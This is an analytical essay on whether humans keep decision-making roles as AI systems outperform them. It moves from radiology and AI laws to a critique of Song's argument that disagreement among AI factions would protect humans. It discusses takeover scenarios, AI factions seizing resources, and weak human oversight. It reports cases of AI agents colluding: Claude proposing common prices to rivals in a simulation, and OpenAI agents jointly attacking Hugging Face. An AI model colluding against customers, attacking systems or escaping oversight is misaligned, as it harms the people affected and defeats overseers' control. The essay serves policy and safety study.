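Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. The average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at record highs. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

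Hinton was wrong that radiologists would lose their jobs, though he may have been partly right about AI's ability to read scans. Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors, talking to patients and deciding which scan to order. Most AI products also do only one thing, such as looking for a stroke or a lump in the lung, and often perform worse in a new hospital than in tests. Hospitals also keep ordering more scans. If software lets a radiologist read twice as many images and demand doubles, she is as busy as before. At least for now, comparative advantage is working here much as Noah Smith hopes.

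Many European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, the second to catch mistakes. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, AI estimated each woman's risk, and only the mammograms of those at highest risk went to a second reader. This cut the number of readings by about 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers than under the usual arrangement. The AI mostly replaced the second reader's oversight, while the first reader still made the decision.

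An AI system can also make the decision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and indicates whether a family doctor should refer the patient to a specialist, without requiring an eye specialist to look at the picture first. The FDA could authorise it because its task is narrow and a specialist examines the patients it refers. Patients it wrongly clears have less protection because they aren't referred for that examination.

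### New rules in both directions

Legislators and governments have been moving the boundary since 2025, some to give machines a formal role and some to reserve one for people:

| Place | Change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement | Rama is legally responsible for Diella |
| Utah | In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs | The AI, once doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug |
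| Illinois | An August 2025 law forbids AI to provide therapy | Licensed therapists, who may use AI for paperwork |
| California | Since January 2025, health insurers may not let AI alone refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary | A doctor or other licensed professional |
| European Union | The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI | People with the power to override the system or stop it |

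Albania's Diella has the weakest claim to a role, despite having the grandest title. Inoue mentions it in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* as a sign that AI is entering politics, and Rama promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. This gives the machine the title and a human the legal power, much as Japan's emperors kept a title while shoguns governed in their name.

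Inoue also describes Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and wanted an AI bot called VIC to make the decisions. Miller's name was on the ballot because only a person could hold the office. He lost, but if he had won, he would have been mayor in name only, having voluntarily given his power to the bot.

Utah's pilot goes further than either of these, since no doctor has to approve each renewal after the trial period. But it excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and a renewal only continues a treatment that a human doctor chose. As with IDx-DR, the state narrowed the decision until a mistake seemed tolerable, then let the machine make it.

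The Illinois law would forbid an AI to practise therapy even if a trial showed that patients recovered faster with it, unless legislators changed the law. California's rule for insurers similarly specifies who must decide. In 2025, California legislators passed a bill to apply the idea to employment, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to dismiss or discipline people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and legislators took up the issue again in 2026.

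The European rules require more of human overseers, who must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and halt it, and must stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. This answers part of Green's criticism, because an official who only signs off on the system's output would not satisfy the law. But requiring people to resist overconfidence in a machine does not ensure that they can.

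The duties also don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Until then, companies can set up their operations around systems that nobody has to oversee in this way, and some may lobby for another delay.

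### Inside the AI companies

No law reserves AI research for humans, and AI companies have a strong incentive to hand over whatever their systems can do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. If the figures are right, people lost the leading role in about a quarter of the work within six months, while clinicians have kept theirs in the seventy years since Meehl.

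That condition is very uncertain, because Anthropic chose the definition of "leads", used its own models to rate the work, and sells the product that the figure makes look impressive. The figure also doesn't show how closely the supervisors check what Claude does. A researcher who redesigns a flawed experiment is fully an overseer, but one who approves forty experiments in a morning may be closer to the inattentive monitor.

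OpenAI's account leaves people a higher role. "Research acceleration" (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security, in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's account is also a description of itself. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

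Chin and colleagues would describe setting priorities as control at a higher level. This may well be the last research role people give up, but no rule reserves it for them. If an AI proposed better research programmes than the staff did, a company under competitive pressure would have the same reason to accept them as it had to accept the code.

### What narrow superiority can't show

These cases refute the claim that a role always passes to whoever performs best. If it did, chess champions and most of the bail judges would have lost theirs. But the cases are poor evidence that people would keep any role under Song's assumption that machines are better at everything, including persuasion and enforcement.

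The choice of cases favours humans. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and lift operators used to take passengers between floors. Both occupations have disappeared so completely that few people would think to include them in a survey of human roles. A survey that covers only jobs that still exist will overstate how often humans keep their roles once machines perform better.

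People who lost one task also had others to move to. Line judges could become match assistants, and radiologists with fewer mammograms to read could spend more time with patients. Employers would have little reason to pay people for this other work if machines also did it better and more cheaply.

Most importantly, people made and enforced the rules that protected people. Chess organisers can keep engines out because an engine can't enter the hall unless a person brings it in, and other people can stop that person. Illinois can ban AI therapists because no AI system can out-argue, outvote or ignore its legislature. Bail judges keep their authority because police officers and jailers obey them and not the risk score. In each case the machine is better at the job, but people are still better at deciding who gets the job and enforcing that decision. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a human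 role when machines are also better at deciding who gets the job and enforcing the decision.

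## Whether disagreement among AI systems would preserve a human role

Even if machines became better than people at deciding who gets a job and enforcing the decision, they would still have to agree on what to decide. Song thinks they couldn't, and so gives a third answer, that humans keep a role because rival AI systems never settle who has the authority to remove humans. If Song is right, people wouldn't have to control the machines or match them at anything to keep a role.

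### Why Song expects deadlock

Song imagines a population of AI systems that share energy, computing power and storage under agreed rules. One group correctly predicts that all of them will suffer a catastrophe unless it gets more than its share, so it takes the extra resources out of turn and prevents it. The other systems then ask who may declare an emergency, who checks the claim afterwards, and whether the next group may do the same. Their skill at managing the shared resources doesn't answer these questions.

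Song uses the term "legitimacy closure" for an order's ability to end such disputes by itself without unacceptable losses. In an order with closure, the parties accept the same answers to four questions: where authority begins, who may suspend the rules, whose interpretation counts when rules conflict, and what finally stops further challenges. A country with a respected supreme court has a good deal of closure, because the losing side accepts a ruling even if it thinks the judges were wrong. Without closure, the order has what Song calls the Many Kings Problem, in which many parties are powerful but none has the standing to settle disputes among the others.

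Song doesn't expect greater intelligence to resolve these disagreements. They depend on values and earlier commitments, so evidence can't settle them, and more intelligent parties would only argue more skilfully. AI systems with different designs and training may also disagree about what counts as evidence or a valid argument.

Stubbornness can also be an advantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins because the other driver has to swerve. Song expects AI factions to adopt "non-computable commitments", founding beliefs that they refuse to revise whatever the evidence. One faction might hold that the original code is sacred, and another that all authority comes from humans. Each could recognise that its belief went beyond the evidence and keep it anyway, since giving it up would break up the coalition and encourage rivals to demand more. Song thinks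 religion has served the same purpose in human societies.

All this is conditional on AI systems being different enough from one another. Song leaves open whether today's systems are.

### Why they might keep humans

Parties that can't settle a dispute themselves may lose less by letting an outsider end it. Suppose two AI factions claim the same power station. Fighting over it would use up 100 units of their combined resources, negotiating a new constitution would use up 30, and keeping a human court would use up 5. If both factions already expect the court's ruling to end the matter, they have a reason to keep it, however slow they find the judges. The judges only need to give an answer that both sides will treat as final, even if it isn't the best one. Japan's emperors were useful to the shoguns in a similar way.

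Song gives three conditions that make an outside authority more valuable. The first is that the parties can reopen their disputes at many levels, so that a dispute about a rule becomes one about who makes the rules. The second is that the burden of settling disputes internally grows faster than the burden of keeping the outsider. The third is that the parties judge by such different standards that they would struggle to persuade one another.

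The factions also have to maintain the outsider's authority. If they start to ignore its rulings or narrow its powers, it will be of no use to them in the next crisis. Song sees this pattern in the review boards that online platforms set up to rule on hard cases, which lose their value when the platform stops deferring to them.

The speed of the dispute matters as much as its cost:

| Type of dispute | Question | Can it wait for humans? | Song's forecast for the human role |
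|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where does authority begin? | Yes | Strong, because humans really did found the order |
| Exception | Who may suspend the rules? | Often not | Weak; humans may only review the decision afterwards |
| Constitutional meaning | Which interpretation governs? | Usually | Strong if the dispute can wait |
| Final authority | What stops further challenge? | Yes | Strong while everyone expects challenges to end with humans |

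The exception is serious. Song cites the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. If AI systems make that decision, they can seize a power station in a second and leave a human court to spend a year reviewing the seizure, by which time there may be nothing left to return. Song later lists exceptions among the disputes in which humans have an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis.

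Even in slow disputes, it isn't clear why the outsider has to be a living human. Song accepts that humans would compete with other ways of ending disputes, such as computer code, measured performance and property law, and a coin toss would take less effort than any of them. Humans have the advantage of having founded the order, but founders don't need to be alive to keep that advantage. Americans still settle disputes under a constitution whose authors died about two centuries ago. AI systems could likewise treat an archive of human writings as their constitution without needing any living person to interpret it.

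A court also needs very few people. Nine human judges could settle every constitutional dispute among the machines while the other eight billion humans had no role. Song's argument, if it works, preserves a role only for the few people who serve on the court.

Rival parties may not turn to an outsider. Song cites systems that run on computer code as evidence that automatic rules can't settle the deepest disputes, and one such dispute, over the cryptocurrency Ethereum, ended in a split. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and took ether worth tens of millions of dollars. The code had run as written, so users disagreed about whether anyone had the right to reverse the theft. Most adopted new software that reversed it, and the rest kept the old version as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The two sides never agreed on who was in charge,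 but they didn't need an outside judge because each could go its own way.

### Three votes that don't add up

Song supports the prediction of deadlock with a mathematical result from List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), which studies how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgements on connected questions into one rational set. The paper starts from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. The same puzzle applies equally to machines.

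Suppose three AI systems have a charter and are considering whether to seize land that belongs to humans. They vote on whether the charter allows seizure in an emergency (p), whether this is an emergency (q), and whether both are true (p and q), which would permit them to seize the land now.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
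| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system is consistent, but the majority is not, because it accepts p and accepts q but rejects the two together. The systems are therefore allowed to seize the land if they vote on the reasons and accept what follows from them, but not if they vote only on the conclusion.

A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem, because List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

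- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements the members could hold, as long as each member's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: every member counts equally, so it doesn't matter who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats every proposition alike. The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements about that proposition, and the same pattern of support always leads to the same verdict.
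- Rational results: the group's judgements are complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

Of the three systems, two accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it has rejected. List and Pettit extend the proof to all groups of two or more.

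### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, and human courts and governments reach decisions all the time. They do it by giving up one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe several ways to do this, and the three AI systems could use any of them:

| Condition they give up | What they do instead | What happens to the land |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Discuss the matter until their views are close enough for majority voting to work | Depends on who changes their mind |
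| Anonymity | Let one system decide | They may seize it if A decides |
| Systematicity | Vote on p and q, then accept what follows | They may seize it |
| Completeness | Accept only what all three accept | No decision |

Only the arrangement in the last row produces the deadlock that Song predicts. List and Pettit doubt that many groups could function this way, because a group that needed everyone's agreement would rarely get anything done. AI systems that can run an economy together have presumably found some other way to make decisions.

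Later research rules out some of these routes. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports that if a group drops anonymity and keeps the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorial, so one member's judgements always prevail. If the group also allows incomplete judgements but still accepts whatever follows from them, the result can be an oligarchy, in which a fixed set of members decides whatever they agree on. Neither arrangement is fair to the AI systems, but this doesn't help humans much, because a dictator or a united oligarchy can still decide to remove them.

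List also points out that the problem doesn't arise with a single yes-or-no question. If the systems vote only on whether to seize the land, a majority can answer without contradicting itself, even if its members have incompatible reasons for voting yes.

Song could reply that choosing a procedure is itself a constitutional question, so the systems would disagree about that too. List and Pettit give this some support, since they expect people to differ over which propositions to treat as premises. But parties can make a bargain without agreeing on a procedure or any other matter of principle. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals with no common authority over them, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves. Each could accept the division without accepting another's view of who was sovereign in Europe, as long as it preferred its share of Poland to a fight.

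Song concedes that clever parties who differ only in what they want should be able to find deals that benefit them all, but argues that AI systems would also see the world differently. That might stop them from agreeing on a constitution, but two systems that both want a coalfield could still divide it. The stubborn commitments Song expects could even help, because a party that can't go back on its word is a more reliable partner.

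### Harm without agreement

Song ends by arguing that no single AI system could dispose of humans because none would have the authority to. But a system can have the power to do something without the authority to do it, a distinction Song also makes with the slogan "Capability is not closure". A faction that controlled enough drones could use them without first reaching a constitutional settlement.

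More AI factions might increase the danger. Suppose there are 20, and each independently has a 5% chance of being both willing and able to destroy humanity. The chance that at least one is both is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The other factions might stop it, so a lot depends on whether attacking humans is easier than defending them. If one faction could release a lethal virus in an afternoon, the other 19 might be too late to stop it, even if they all opposed it.

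Song gives a partial reply with the "coexistence corridor", in which several powers survive side by side because all-out war would do each of them too much damage. Some factions would want humans as judges or founders, some might consult them as an unpredictable source of ideas, and some might preserve them as people preserve rare species. Others would have no use for humans. Song says humans are safe if the factions that find them useful are strong.

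This is plausible, since a small country can survive between two empires if one of them would fight to keep the other out. But human safety would then depend on powerful AI systems that wanted humans around, whereas Song set out to show that humans didn't need any faction's favour. Humans would again need either leverage or AI systems that care about them.

Deadlock among AI systems protects humans only if the systems must agree before any of them can remove humans. If one faction has already started to take farmland and the others need a unanimous vote to stop it, deadlock lets the faction continue. Song assumes that disagreement would leave humans as they are, but it could equally prevent the systems from protecting them.

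Humans could also lose their role without anyone proposing it, for example if competing companies each replace their staff with cheaper machines. A human court might survive this, but disagreement among AI systems about constitutional law wouldn't protect most workers' jobs.

Disagreement can also turn violent. Song calls the worst case "escalatory fragmentation", in which nobody can settle the disputes and the conflicts keep growing. If two AI factions destroyed each other's power stations, hospitals on the same grid would lose electricity, and patients could be harmed even though neither faction had passed judgment on humanity.

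### Whether AI systems cooperate in practice

Researchers who study groups of AI agents worry about too much agreement as well as too little. *Multi-agent risks from advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025), which Song cites, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), seven factors can contribute to these failures, including unequal information, selection pressures and difficulty making commitments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also lists both agents that work at cross-purposes and agents that collude to get round safety limits. Song's argument requires AI systems to work at cross-purposes much more often than they collude, at least on questions that matter to humans.

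Song expects more capable AI systems to disagree more, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) concludes that the potential for collusion rises with capability. The agents in that study could take only a limited range of actions, and colluding on a task is much easier than agreeing on a constitution, but a group of AI systems could cause harm without agreeing on one.

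A simulated market is closer to what Song has in mind, because the agents were competitors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Claude proposed common prices to rival agents and later observed that the coordination had worked. The agents remained rivals and did not need to settle who was in charge of the market. They cooperated on the one thing that benefited all of them, at the expense of customers, who had no part in the deal. This is the same kind of bargain as the partition of Poland, although a few simulated businesses are very different from a society of superintelligences.

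The best-known real case is the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents acted together in the attack over several days. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so the attack went ahead without all of them.

That case doesn't refute Song, whose argument is about systems with different designs and training. All the agents belonged to OpenAI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, but many of the agents must have been copies of the same model or close relatives. Copies share their training, and therefore many of the assumptions that Song expects rivals to dispute. Their cooperation is weak evidence about whether an OpenAI system would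 cooperate with a Chinese one.

Song begins with the thousands of AI systems already in use, as if each were a separate party to the disagreement. But a thousand copies of one model may behave more like a single faction that can do a thousand things at once. The number of independent factions could then be closer to the number of leading AI companies than to the number of agents, and any one faction could be large enough to do great damage by itself.

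An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shared the concern about coordination. This expert worried less about the first human-level AI suddenly taking off than about many systems working together too fast for people to oversee. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had intended. These are individual opinions and don't show what most of the 272 experts think.

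Song describes some better tests. One would set up groups of agents, vary how firmly they hold to their founding commitments, and see which coalitions last. If coalitions with firmer commitments repeatedly fell apart sooner, across different model designs, that would cast doubt on Song's account of why disagreement persists. It would also count against the account if very different systems settled on one constitution without any of them having gained dominance.

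### Copying away the disagreement

Song's most important concession is that disagreement among AI systems could be removed with far fewer resources than it would take to defeat rival factions. A human empire that wanted its subjects to think alike had to spend generations on schools and police, but AI developers have faster methods. They can merge two models by combining their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, or use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. A company could also buy its rivals and run everything on one system.

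Song thinks one AI power could end the rivalry for good only if three conditions were met at the same time. It must be strong enough that its rivals would lose more than they gain by resisting, it must eliminate the other designs that produce different judgements, and competition must shrink until stubborn commitments no longer bring an advantage. These conditions conflict because the attempt to dominate would normally make the resisters more stubborn. Merging and copying ease the conflict because they can remove a rival way of thinking without a fight.

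Song admits that present conditions do not favour coexistence, since a few large companies with overlapping infrastructure develop the most advanced AI. This admission, near the end of the essay, is surprising because the opening pages state flatly that AI systems cannot agree. The remaining claim is that humans might keep a role if someone preserves the differences among AI systems.

Song regards that as a choice for designers and policymakers. Governments could block mergers between AI companies, for example. Distillation would be harder to prevent, because anyone with enough access to a model can collect its answers. People also probably shouldn't want AI systems to disagree about everything. If every developer adopted Russell's design and it worked, all the machines would aim to satisfy human preferences. Encouraging some of them to reject that aim, so that they could never unite, could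 harm the people it was meant to protect.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also want to keep any one power from dominating, but they propose legal checks and balances rather than relying on AI systems failing to agree. They treat advanced AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and each of the four would check the others. The plan assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can still distribute power, so people would have to put the checks in place while they still run them.
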